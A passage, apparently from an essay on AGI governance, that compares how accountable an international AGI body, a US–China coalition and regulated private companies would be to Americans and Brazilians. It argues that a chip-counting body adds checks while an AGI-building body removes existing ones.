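Which arrangement is most accountable also depends on where a person lives. Americans can vote against a government that runs an AGI project badly, and would give up some of that control by sharing the project with eight other countries. A Brazilian, who has no vote in the United States, would clearly have more say under IAIGO, where Brazil would have votes in the Assembly and a tribunal to hear its appeals. The US–China coalition would give Brazil no vote and no court, whereas Brazilian judges and regulators can act against a private company that does business in Brazil. On accountability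 alone, a Brazilian could reasonably prefer regulated companies to that coalition, although the coalition might still be safer.

The comparison with bad alternatives therefore strengthens the case for some designs much more than others. If a body counts chips, companies can still be sued and governments can still be voted out, so it adds a check without removing any. A body that builds AGI would replace those companies and national projects, and its founders would have to create new checks to make up for the ones lost with them.
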